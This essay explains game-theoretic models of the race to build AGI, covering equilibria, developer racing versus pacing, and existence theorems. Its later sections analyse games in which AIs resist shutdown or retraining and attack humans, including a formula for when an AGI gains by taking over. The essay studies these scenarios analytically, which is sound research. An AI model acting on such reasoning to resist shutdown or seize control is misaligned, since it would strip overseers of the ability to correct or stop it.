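# The Race to Artificial General Intelligence as a Game with Many Players, and What Can Be Proved About Its Equilibria

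## What a game is and what can be asked about its equilibria

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments, above all those of the United States and China, use industrial policy and export controls to keep their own side ahead. Each must decide how fast to go and how much care to take, and the outcome for each also depends on what the others decide. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. An analyst writes down who takes part, what they can do and what they want, and then asks which combinations of choices are stable, meaning that no participant would gain by changing only its own choice.

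Much of the argument about AGI is over whether firms should *race*, developing at full speed, or *pace*, holding development to the speed at which safety advances. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, and the heads of several rival firms soon backed the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that each firm may still be reluctant to slow down because it expects a rival to press ahead. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on the game the firms are in.

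John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general form in a 1944 book, and John Nash, a graduate student at Princeton, added the notion of equilibrium that most of the field now uses. American military agencies provided most of the early funding, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues recalled in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994). The RAND Corporation, a research institute with US Air Force funding, became the other main centre besides Princeton, and interest moved from missile defence and fighter duels to nuclear deterrence, with Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn among the contributors. Political scientists later modelled arms races as games. Separately, economists including Glenn Loury began in 1979 to model firms competing to be first with an invention. In the earliest of these models, each firm made a single investment decision. Later models let firms observe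 each other's progress, so a firm that was behind might give up or leapfrog the leader. The worst that could happen to a firm in these patent races was to lose, but Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that one firm's research causes a disaster for both. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, compares AGI with the early nuclear age and models the United States and China as two players.

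### The parts of a game

A game consists of its players, the actions open to each, what each knows when it acts, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A *payoff* is a number that ranks outcomes by one player's own goals and values. Often only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a player whose three options score 3, 2 and 1, where scores of 7,326, 12.6 and minus a million would describe the same preferences. The sizes matter when outcomes depend on chance, because a player must then weigh, say, a small probability of ruin against a likely prize.

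Players' payoffs need not reflect selfish aims. The encyclopedia gives the example of two saints, each wishing only to feed the starving children of a different city, who face the same dilemma as two robbers bargaining with the police. Two AI developers could face it too, even if each sincerely believes that the world will be safer if it reaches AGI first.

An *action* is a single move, such as racing this year. A *strategy* is a plan for what a player does in every situation it may face, such as pacing for as long as the other firm paces and racing from the day it stops. If each player moves once, without seeing the other's move, actions and strategies are the same. A strategy is *pure* if it uses no chance and *mixed* if it randomises, for instance by racing with probability one quarter.

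A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff given what the others do. A strategy is *strictly dominant* if it gives a player a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the others do. A player with such a strategy does not need to predict what its rivals will do. Most players have no such strategy, so their best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Two players in equilibrium may still both be able to gain by changing their strategies together.

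### Two developers, two choices

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to pace or to race. Each cell below lists A's payoff first. The numbers come from the encyclopedia's example of the robbers, with pacing in place of silence and racing in place of confession.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

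A cell is an equilibrium if neither developer would gain by switching alone. If both pace, A can switch to racing and get 4 instead of 3, so that cell is not an equilibrium. If A paces while B races, A gets 0 and could get 2 by racing too, which rules out that cell and its mirror image. If both race, a developer that switches alone drops from 2 to 0. Joint racing is therefore the only equilibrium, and racing is dominant because it gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the rival does.

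This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at RAND in 1950, and its name to the mathematician Albert Tucker. Kuhn and colleagues instead say that Tucker invented it that spring for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. The example showed early on that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Both developers prefer a payoff of 3 to the equilibrium payoff of 2, but neither can get it by changing only its own choice. The AI Safety Book's *Game Theory* offers this as a reason why AI races might continue even when all parties agree that they risk catastrophe.

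Talking beforehand does not help. If A believes B's promise to pace, A does better by racing, and B knows it. It also does not help if B waits to see what A does, because B's best reply to either move is to race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a table like this as the model behind the case for racing, then disputes that the model is right. Changing a few of the numbers changes the conclusion. The next table uses the payoffs from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Here, pacing replaces hunting stag.

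| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the extra danger of a race outweighs the prize for winning it, the best outcome for each developer is that nobody races. Joint pacing is then an equilibrium, because a developer that switches alone falls from 4 to 3. Joint racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that switches alone falls from 3 to 0. The two cells where only one developer races are not equilibria, because the developer that paces gets 0 and could get 3 by racing. This game, called a *stag hunt*, therefore has two pure equilibria, and both players prefer joint pacing.

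The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each developer paces with probability 3/4. If B paces with probability p, A averages 4p by pacing and earns 3 by racing, so A is indifferent only when p is 3/4. The same is true for B, so neither can gain by changing its odds. Each developer averages 3, no more than under joint racing, and the probability that one of them paces alone is 3/8.

### Empty threats and long memories

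AGI development goes on for years, and players can react to each other. In such a game, Nash's definition allows some plans that nobody would carry out, because it requires only that no player would gain by departing from the plan.

A leading state chooses whether to pace or race, and a rival has threatened to sabotage the leader's data centres if it races. If the leader paces, each gets a payoff of 2. If it races and the rival does nothing, the leader gets 3 and the rival gets 1. If it races and the rival carries out the threat, they go to war and each gets 0. "The leader paces; the rival would sabotage" is a Nash equilibrium because racing would reduce the leader's payoff from 2 to 0, and the rival gets 2 whatever it plans to do if the leader races. But if the leader did race, the rival would get 1 by doing nothing and 0 by sabotaging, so it would do nothing. A leader that sees that the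 threat is empty will therefore race.

A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such cases. Its strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories that those strategies would never produce. In a short game, we can find it by working backwards from the last move. Here, that leaves "the leader races; the rival does nothing". With other numbers, the threat would be credible. If the rival feared the leader's success enough to prefer war, it would carry out the sabotage if the leader raced, so the leader would pace.

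Long games usually have many subgame-perfect equilibria, because players can condition their actions on anything that has happened. A *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the current state, not on how it was reached. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, the state consists of each firm's capability and the level safety work has reached. "Pause if I am ahead and my system has outrun safety" is a Markov strategy in that game. "Race for ever if the other firm has ever raced" is not, because it can prescribe different actions in the same state, depending on whether the other firm raced earlier.

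Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, defend the restriction because it reduces the number of equilibria, keeps strategies simple and stops players from acting on past events that no longer affect payoffs. Ignoring such events can be a drawback, since the fear of setting off a permanent race may be what keeps two firms pacing. Maskin and Tirole also quote an objection from the economist Ariel Rubinstein that a player who expects simple strategies must keep expecting a bargainer to ask for half, even after that bargainer has asked for 60 per cent in seventeen rounds. They reply that the example really describes players unsure of each other's preferences, which calls for a different model where beliefs do respond to behaviour. That seems fair as a defence of the definition, but real developers are unsure of each other's preferences, so the objection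 still matters when anyone applies a Markov model to them.

### Five questions

People who say that a race to AGI "has an equilibrium", or that racing "is the equilibrium", may be answering any of five questions.

1. Does the game have an equilibrium at all? (existence)
2. Does it have only one? (uniqueness)
3. Which strategies are equilibria, under which values of the model's parameters? (characterisation)
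4. If there are several, which one would the players choose? (selection)
5. Would players who adjust their behaviour step by step ever end up at one? (convergence)

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is dominant, and this answers all the questions together. Joint racing is an equilibrium, it is the only one, and any player who drifts towards the action with the higher payoff will end up racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns more than once that the prisoner's dilemma is not typical, but the game is so familiar that it is easy to expect the same of others.

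Whether an equilibrium exists is the question with the most general answer. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may use mixed strategies, in which they randomise over their actions. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. For example, a fugitive must cross one of several bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. If both choose the same bridge, the fugitive would do better to switch, and if they choose different bridges, the pursuer would. They can reach an equilibrium only by randomising.

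Whether an equilibrium is unique affects what anyone could do about a race. If joint racing is the only equilibrium, changing the developers' expectations of each other will not end the race, and somebody has to change the payoffs. If joint pacing is also an equilibrium, changing those expectations may be enough.

For a symmetric game with two players and two actions, characterisation takes a couple of lines. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, names the two quantities that decide it. "Greed" is what a player gains by racing when the other paces, and "fear" is what it gains by racing when the other races. Joint pacing is an equilibrium exactly when greed is zero or less, and joint racing exactly when fear is zero or more. In the first table greed is 1 and fear is 2; in the second greed is −1 and fear is 3. If greed is positive and fear negative,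 the game is *chicken*, and in each of its pure equilibria one player races while the other paces. Richer models take more work but give answers of the same form. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and pacing are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. Applying such a conditional result still requires an estimate of the risk.

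The difficulty in the stag hunt is equilibrium selection. We know that equilibria exist and can list them all, but A cannot tell from the list what to do. A gets more if both developers pace, but racing is safer because it gives A 3 whatever B does. If A thought B equally likely to pace or race, A would expect only 2 from pacing and would race. As Skyrms puts it, mutual benefit pulls rational players one way and personal risk the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that can race or pause. Their framework shows which outcomes would be stable, but not what the other player will do.

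Whether the players will reach an equilibrium is also an open question. Suppose both developers are racing but would prefer that both pace. Each would have to change its mind about what the other will do, and Skyrms observes that the theory of rational choice, as usually conceived, does not explain how or why that might happen. He also tries a model without deliberation, in which a large population plays the game in pairs and the more successful strategy spreads. With the payoffs above, pacing does better than racing only while more than three quarters of the population pace. If 70 per cent pace at the start, pacing earns 2.8 and racing earns 3, so pacing declines until everyone races, whereas if 80 per cent pace at the start, everyone ends up pacing. The starting point can therefore decide the outcome, and the list of equilibria contains no information about it. The 75 per cent threshold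 is not a forecast for AGI, because a handful of developers in a race that happens once are not a large population with time to learn. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule of adjustment meeting a few minimal conditions can be relied on to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game.

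## Who the players are, what they want and what they can do

Answering any of the five questions requires first defining a game, and the modeller's choices in defining it often determine the answer. Two people who agree on every fact about AI development can still define different games because they disagree about who the players are, what they want or what moves they have.

### Who counts as a player

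The players are firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and states in Root's and in Roussel and colleagues'. An AI can be a player too, if it pursues goals of its own and anticipates what others will do. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) has just two players, "humans" and "AIs". Salib and Goldstein borrow this simplification from models of war, which treat a whole state as one decision-maker. They think it may be accurate for AIs, because a million copies of one system, with identical goals and the means to coordinate, would behave as one player, and because the first AGI might draw investment away from any others.

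Treating humanity as a single player is harder to defend, for a reason that Salib and Goldstein give. A company that shuts down a disobedient AI gets the benefit of a better-behaved replacement, but the danger of retaliation falls on everyone who might side with the company. Suppose that the shutdown is worth 10 to the company and that the expected damage is 100, of which the company bears 1. A single player called "humanity" would weigh 10 against 100 and leave the system running, but the company weighs 10 against 1 and shuts it down. The model with one human player therefore predicts the wrong move even though all its numbers are right. A model that treats a country as one player can make the same mistake if the country's leading developer takes most of the profit from racing and bears little of the risk.

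A group may also have no consistent goal. Suppose three government bodies set a country's AI policy by majority vote. The defence ministry prefers racing, then pacing, then a treaty with inspections. The safety agency prefers pacing, then a treaty, then racing. The foreign ministry prefers a treaty, then racing, then pacing. Two of the three prefer racing to pacing, two prefer pacing to a treaty, and two prefer a treaty to racing. No payoff function can represent this country's preferences, because racing would need a higher number than pacing, pacing a higher number than a treaty, and a treaty a higher number than racing. The country's policy will depend on who decides the order of the votes.

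Developers face a similar problem when they train a model on feedback from people who disagree. *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI* asks which people get to give the feedback and recommends social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, for deciding what to do with it. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* describes that theory as too narrow, because it often covers only how members affect the group, and calls for a "vertical game theory" that also covers how groups shape what their members want.

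Until someone supplies one, a modeller has to pick a level and justify it. Treating a company or a state as one player is reasonable when a single person or body makes the decision and bears most of the consequences, or when the factions rank the relevant options the same way. Otherwise the modeller can split the player into factions, but must then add a rule, such as a vote or a veto, that turns the factions' choices into the action their rivals see.

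### From goals to payoffs

In a stag hunt between two developers, each gains 4 if both pace, 3 if it races, whatever its rival does, and 0 if it paces alone. These numbers are each developer's own gains, in money or security. They are also its payoffs if it cares about nothing else.

Many writers on great powers think states also care about relative gains. Suppose each player's payoff is its own gain minus *w* times its rival's. Joint pacing then gives each player 4 − 4*w*, while racing against a pacing rival still gives 3 because the rival gains nothing. Joint pacing therefore stops being an equilibrium once *w* exceeds 1/4. Two states that object to each other's gains even a third as much as they value their own cannot sustain it, even if their views of the technology and the danger stay the same.

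Concern for others has the opposite effect. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each player gains 3 if both pace and 2 if both race, and that if only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. If each player then adds *a* times the other's gain to its own, joint pacing gives each 3 + 3*a* and racing against a pacing rival gives 4, so joint pacing becomes an equilibrium when *a* reaches 1/3. Joint racing remains an equilibrium until *a* exceeds 1. Between these values both are equilibria, and the developers are in a stag hunt. Adding or subtracting two players' gains requires a common unit, which was unnecessary in the original game.

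Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, go further and propose replacing Nash equilibrium with *Berge equilibrium*, in which each player maximises the other's payoff. They acknowledge that this is demanding, because each side must know what the other wants and believe that the other is also being generous, and someone must be able to detect and punish cheating. They find that humans and current AI systems meet none of these conditions. With two players, though, a Berge equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with the payoffs swapped, so modelling altruism requires evidence that the players have altruistic payoffs rather than a new theory of equilibrium.

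Whether a player seeks profit or survival matters most when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a firm and a government agree that racing brings a payoff of 10 with probability 95 per cent and a catastrophe otherwise, while pacing brings 6 for certain. If the firm counts the catastrophe as bankruptcy, with a payoff of 0, it expects 9.5 from racing and so races. If the government counts the catastrophe as −100, it expects 4.5 from racing and so paces.

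### Values that change during play

To have a payoff function, a player must be able to compare any two outcomes, and its preferences must not form a circle like those of the three ministries. Its ranking of outcomes must also stay the same until the game ends, because working backwards from the last move requires assuming that each player's preferences won't change.

A modeller can account for changing circumstances by letting the payoffs depend on the AIs' capability. If AIs grow stronger, for example, they may gain more from attacking people. Salib and Goldstein advise against giving AIs a right to improve themselves for this reason.

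Players' values can also change. Suppose a developer sincerely plans to stop at some level of capability, but by the time it gets there, it will be controlled by investors who would rather go on. Its plan to stop is no more credible than a rival's bluff. A modeller who foresees the change can treat the developer before and after it as two players, and may then find that the earlier one should bind the later one through its charter. If nobody foresees the change, an equilibrium of the original game cannot be used to predict what happens afterwards. Mossakowski and Grass, discussing the AI researcher Stuart Russell's proposals, call human goals "neither clear nor stable" and expect an AGI to develop norms of its own.

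In a game with an AI, one player may be able to change the other's values. Salib and Goldstein count retraining an AI as an attack on it and score the result by the goals it had before retraining, though the result might be a success by the goals it has afterwards.

### What a player can do

In the simplest models, each player chooses between two speeds, race and pace. Richer models let a player choose how much to spend or how fast its capability grows. Safety effort can be a separate choice. A developer that can choose only its speed has to slow down to be safe, but one that can also hire safety researchers may not need to. Disclosure, such as publishing test results or admitting inspectors, changes what rivals know, so the modeller must first specify what each player knows without it. To include sabotage, the modeller must specify its cost and its chance of success.

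Agreements are easy to model badly, because signing one is only talk unless the game also includes a way to detect and penalize a breach. Salib and Goldstein apply this to a peace contract between humans and AIs. If one side broke the contract by destroying the other, there would be no court left to hear a lawsuit and perhaps nobody left to bring one.

Leaving an action out of the model can create an equilibrium that doesn't exist in the real game. In the stag hunt, joint pacing is an equilibrium because a player who switches to racing openly gets 3 instead of 4. If players can also race in secret, and doing so against a pacing rival gives them 5, joint pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Adding actions can also create new equilibria that use them, but it cannot make a combination of old actions an equilibrium if it wasn't one before, because any player who gained by switching can still switch.

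### Developers whose moves are AI agents

Developers may soon leave many of their decisions to AI systems, which would make their main choice which system to deploy. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) models this as a *learning game*. The players are the developers, who simultaneously deploy AI agents that act for them from then on. Each agent is a learning algorithm, a rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has observed so far.

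With two developers, let A(*a*, *b*) be the total reward that the first can expect over time if it deploys agent *a* and its rival deploys *b*, with later rewards counting for less, and let B(*a*, *b*) be the rival's total. The pair (*a*, *b*) is a *learning equilibrium* if

A(*a*, *b*) ≥ A(*a*′, *b*) for every other agent *a*′, and B(*a*, *b*) ≥ B(*a*, *b*′) for every other agent *b*′.

This is Nash's condition applied to the choice of agent. For example, suppose the two agents play the prisoner's dilemma every month, and each paces until the other races, then races forever. A developer that switched to an agent that always races would get 4 in the first month and 2 in each later month, instead of 3 every month. It would not gain if next month's reward counts at least half as much as this month's, so the original two agents form a learning equilibrium. Two agents that always race form another.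 An agent that paces in one company's tests may therefore race once it meets a different agent, and Clifton concludes that developers cannot establish an agent's safety by examining it alone.

Clifton would also like the equilibrium to maximise some measure of everyone's welfare, such as the sum of the rewards. But the developers may aim at different equilibria or start from different beliefs about each other's private information. They could avoid both problems by building one agent together, though Clifton is unsure how likely that is.

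The model deliberately assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its developer values, so that coordination can be studied separately from alignment. It also assumes that developers can't replace an agent once they deploy it. Real developers replace their agents several times a year, and if they can do so after seeing a rival's agent, the game is different from the one modeled.

### Humans against an AGI

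An AI that does not faithfully pursue its developer's goals can become a player itself. Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically, and are strong enough to resist control but not strong enough to fight without risk. Each side can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely, and AIs attack by permanently disempowering people. In each pair of payoffs, the humans' payoff is listed first.

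| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. The payoffs are based on four assumptions: the winner takes what the loser would have used, fighting destroys resources, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one does. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a stag hunt or a game of chicken might fit instead. They choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

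They then ask whether law could change the outcome. Suppose AIs get a right not to be deleted, so that an AI that obeys while humans exploit it ends up with 1,500 instead of 0, leaving humans 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to attacking (1,000), and humans prefer exploiting to ignoring (3,000), so the war ends, though on poor terms for the AIs. But if the payoff from a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain exists, because the AIs need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, which adds up to more than 4,000. Humans could also repeal the right once it became burdensome, and AIs would know that.

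Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges a side has gained more from trade than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which lasting trade and mutual attack are both equilibria.

They leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But if each exchange counts δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough. With daily trade, next year must matter at least 80 per cent as much as this year, which seems attainable. With monthly trade, the figure is over 99 per cent. People must also keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an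 AI that is better at everything could gain by hiring people, provided that its scarce resource is one people can do without, such as computer chips. If the scarce resource is energy, which people also need, the AI does better by taking the power stations.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives the AGI's payoffs instead of assuming them. The AGI earns 1 per period while it runs. In each period humans shut it down with probability *p*. It can instead take over at a one-off cost *C*, after which it runs for ever. If the next period counts γ times as much as the present one, its gain from taking over is

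Δ = γ/(1 − γ) − *C* − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, the AGI gains from taking over if it gives up less than about 49 periods' reward to do so. Saklakov then adds a game in which humans either trust the AGI or preempt it by shutting it down, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. Under the resulting theorem, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium if Δ is negative, but no peaceful equilibrium exists if Δ is zero or more.

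When Δ is exactly zero, this depends on the tie-breaking rule. An indifferent AGI does not gain by fighting, so trust and cooperation are still a Nash equilibrium. A positive Δ also does not guarantee the open conflict that Saklakov predicts. An AGI facing preemption gets 0 if it submits and an unspecified "low" payoff if it fights. If that payoff is negative, the AGI would submit, but humans would rather trust an AGI that submits, and a trusted AGI would fight. The best responses then form a cycle, and the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

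A larger problem is that *p* stays the same even when humans choose trust. If trusting the AGI means not shutting it down, *p* is 0 and the formula reduces to Δ = −*C* − 1. This is negative however patient or misaligned the AGI is, so a peaceful equilibrium always exists. The conflict in this model comes from people's inability to promise to leave the AGI running, and from the assumption that the AGI wants power only to keep running. An AGI that also wanted our resources, as in Salib and Goldstein's game, might attack even people it trusted. Saklakov only conjectures that, with several AGIs or several human factions, a single AGI with something to gain from a takeover could destabilise everyone.

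Mossakowski and Grass discuss an argument by Totschnig that starts from a stag hunt and concludes that humanity should surrender first if the AGI is likely enough to be cooperative. They reply that a game with only "attack" and "surrender", and one turn each, leaves out every way people could show that they are willing to cooperate.

### The objection that people write the rules

People build and train these systems and pass the laws that govern them, so they could change the game if it has a bad equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein rely on this power when they propose new rights.

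Writing a rule is also a move in a game. A legislature that lets AIs own property, or a company that changes how it trains them, is playing a larger game against rivals, voters and owners who have their own payoffs. A rule lasts only if those who could repeal or ignore it do better by keeping it, which is the equilibrium condition again. A right not to be deleted is unlikely to meet this condition, because humans lose whatever AIs gain from it. Rule-writers must also know which moves to regulate. The British government's AI security institute, UK AISI, lists this as an open problem in designing rules for AI, since models may have capabilities we don't anticipate.

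The objection still has some force. In a stag hunt, changing the players' expectations may be enough, and Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs rights could do this by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

### Can everyone reach an efficient equilibrium?

*Game theory work on AI alignment with diverse AI systems, human individuals, & human groups?*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, considers a far larger game, with many AI systems, billions of people and millions of groups, all with different values. It asks whether there is a plausible model in which they reach a *Pareto-efficient* equilibrium, one where nobody could do better without somebody doing worse, or whether someone has proved this impossible. A person who replied pointed to organisations that study conflict between AI systems, but knew of no realistic model. *AI alignment with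 humans… but with which humans?* raises a similar doubt, and expects most behavioural scientists to find it highly dubious that one AI could be aligned with many users in nested hierarchies of power and status.

In its general form the question has no single answer. The stag hunt has an efficient equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma does not, so nobody can prove that one always exists or that it never does. A proof has to be about a particular game or class of games, and to state one we would have to specify:

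1. the players, including whether a company counts in addition to its staff, and whether copies of an AI count once or many times;
2. their actions and the order of play, including which promises someone can enforce;
3. what each player knows about the others;
4. each player's payoff for every outcome, with sizes that allow it to compare gambles, and how its values change if they do;
5. the kind of equilibrium, such as Nash or subgame-perfect;
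6. the standard of efficiency, meaning whose payoffs count and whether the alternatives include only what the listed actions can produce or every possible division of resources;
7. what "reach" means: existence, selection or convergence.

Efficiency is a much weaker condition than alignment, although the EA Forum post equates an efficient equilibrium with "true 'alignment'". In Salib and Goldstein's first table, the outcome in which AIs destroy an unsuspecting humanity is efficient, because any other outcome would leave the AIs worse off. That outcome is not an equilibrium, but the outcome in which humans exploit obedient AIs is both efficient and an equilibrium. A theorem about alignment therefore also needs a condition on how well each party fares.

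## When an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist

Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) proves that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, whatever the payoffs are. This covers two developers choosing between racing and pacing, as well as forty developers each choosing among a thousand possible budgets.

### Why Nash's theorem holds

The proof shows that a certain rule has a *fixed point*, an input that is among the outputs the rule gives for it. The rule takes a list of strategies, one for each player, and returns every player's best responses to the others' strategies. A fixed point is a Nash equilibrium because each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

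In the stag hunt between two developers, A's best response is to race if B's probability of pacing, *p*, is below 3/4 and to pace if it is above. At exactly 3/4, pacing with any probability is a best response. The graph of A's best probability of pacing against *p* is therefore flat at 0 until *p* reaches 3/4, rises vertically to 1, and stays there. Because the game is symmetric, each point where this graph meets the diagonal, on which A's probability equals *p*, is an equilibrium in which both developers pace with the same probability. The graph meets the diagonal at 0, 3/4 and 1, which are the three equilibria of the stag hunt.

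In chicken, the graph starts along the top and drops to the bottom, because the best response to a rival that races is to pace. It must cross the diagonal on the vertical stretch, where the player mixes. Without mixed strategies, that stretch would be missing and the graph could jump over the diagonal.

Nash used a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani that extends this picture to any number of dimensions. It requires the set of possible strategy lists to be closed, bounded and free of holes and dents, which is true of probabilities. Any mixture of two best responses must also be a best response, and it is, because a mixture's payoff is the average of its parts' payoffs. Finally, the graph of best responses must have no missing points along its edges, and it has none because average payoffs change gradually as the probabilities change.

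### Continuous choices, jumps and changing states

A developer that can spend any amount of money has infinitely many actions, so Nash's theorem does not cover games that include one. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a mixed equilibrium still exists if every player's set of actions is *compact* and all payoffs are *continuous*. A range of budgets is compact if it includes both a minimum and a maximum. Payoffs are continuous if a tiny change in anyone's action never makes them jump. A closely related theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium if each player's payoff is also *concave* in its own action, so that each extra unit of spending helps less than the one before, or hurts more.

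Races to AGI may not meet either of Glicksberg's conditions. Capability has no known upper limit, so the set of actions may be unbounded. Suppose that two developers each choose a capability level at no cost, and the higher one wins. Against any strategy, even a random one, a developer can choose a level high enough to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In equilibrium, both developers would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible, so the game has no equilibrium of any kind.

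Costs usually solve this problem by limiting how much a developer would invest. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model competition on AI leaderboards in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. Winning is worth at most 1 to a developer in their model, so any investment that costs more than 1 is worse than investing nothing. Excluding those investments leaves a compact range. The same step works whenever the prize has a finite value and costs eventually exceed it, but it fails for a developer that treats AGI as infinitely valuable.

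An equilibrium can also fail to exist when payoffs jump. If the winner takes all, a developer that is level with its rival gains a great deal from an arbitrarily small lead. A threshold for disaster can also produce a jump. Suppose that a developer's payoff equals its capability below 1 and falls to 0 if its capability reaches 1. Wherever it stops below 1, it would do better to stop slightly closer to 1, so it has no best choice. Randomising does not help, because some capability below 1 always gives a higher payoff than the random choice gives on average. A game that includes this developer therefore has no equilibrium. But if disaster strikes only above 1, the developer's best choice is to stop at 1. Nobody could distinguish the two cases by measurement, so the failure comes from how the model treats a single point and not from anything about AI.

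Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that many games with such jumps still have a mixed equilibrium. Roughly, their conditions require that the action sets are closed intervals and that payoffs jump only where players' actions match in some way, as at a tie. At a jump, the players' total payoff must not suddenly drop, and a player must lose nothing by changing their action slightly in one direction. The disaster threshold violates the condition on total payoff. In 1999 Philip Reny found a more general condition. Roughly, whenever a combination of strategies is not an equilibrium, some player must have an alternative that does better and would still do better if the rivals changed their strategies slightly.

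Nash's theorem applies if we treat every real race as finite because money comes in cents and computer chips in whole units, but the equilibrium may only reflect the limit that the modeller chose. For example, the two developers naming capability levels both name 1,000 if that is the highest level allowed, and both name a million if the limit is raised to a million.

A race that unfolds over years can be modelled as a *stochastic game*, in which the players' actions affect which state they will be in next. If each of two firms can be at any of five levels of capability, and safety research can be at any of three, the race has 75 states. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that such a game has a Markov perfect equilibrium if the players may randomise, if players, states and actions are finite in number, and if payoffs count for less the later they arrive. This discounting keeps each firm's total payoff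 finite and prevents the distant future from making that total jump when strategies change slightly.

The guarantee depends on both the number of states and the division of time into periods. In 2013 Yehuda Levy constructed discounted games with a continuum of states that have no equilibrium of this kind, and in continuous time some strategies do not determine what happens.

### The race as an all-pay auction

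In an *all-pay auction*, the highest bidder gets the prize but every bidder pays its bid. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) notes that economists have used it to model lobbying, political campaigns and research races. In a race to AGI, the bid is what a developer spends, and a losing developer cannot get its money back.

Suppose two developers each value the prize at 10 and choose how much to spend at the same time, with a coin toss to settle a tie. No pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium. If one developer spends more than the other, it can spend slightly less and still win. If both spend the same amount below 10, either can guarantee a win by spending a cent more. If both spend the same amount and it is 10 or more, each expects to lose at least 5 and would rather spend nothing.

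To find a mixed equilibrium, let F(*x*) be the probability that the rival bids less than *x*. A bid of *x* then earns, on average,

10F(*x*) − *x*.

A developer randomises only among bids that earn it the same amount, so this expression must equal a constant over the range of bids it uses. That constant is zero. Neither developer can choose any single bid with positive probability, because the other would then bid just above it. The lowest bid in the range therefore almost never wins and cannot earn more than zero. It cannot earn less than zero either, or the developer would stay out. So F(*x*) = *x*/10, which means that each developer is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 10.

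Against such a rival, a bid of 3 wins with probability 0.3 and earns 3 on average, which is what it costs. Every other bid up to 10 also breaks even on average, and higher bids lose money, so neither developer can gain by changing its strategy. Each spends 5 on average, so together they spend an average of 10, the full value of the prize, and neither expects to gain from racing. Baye and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium for two equal bidders.

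If the developers are unequal, the weaker one sometimes stays out. Baye and colleagues show that a bidder who gets more from each unit of effort behaves like one who values the prize more, so their results also cover a race between a more and a less capable team. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to the stronger developer and 8 to the weaker. The stronger one is then equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 8. The weaker one bids nothing with probability 0.2 and otherwise is also equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 8. The stronger developer expects to gain 2 and the weaker one nothing. In some races, one player's investment also affects the others' payoffs, as it would if research leaked or made everyone less safe. For these races, *Asymmetric all-pay auctions* (2024) proves that an equilibrium exists and gives a method for calculating the strategies.

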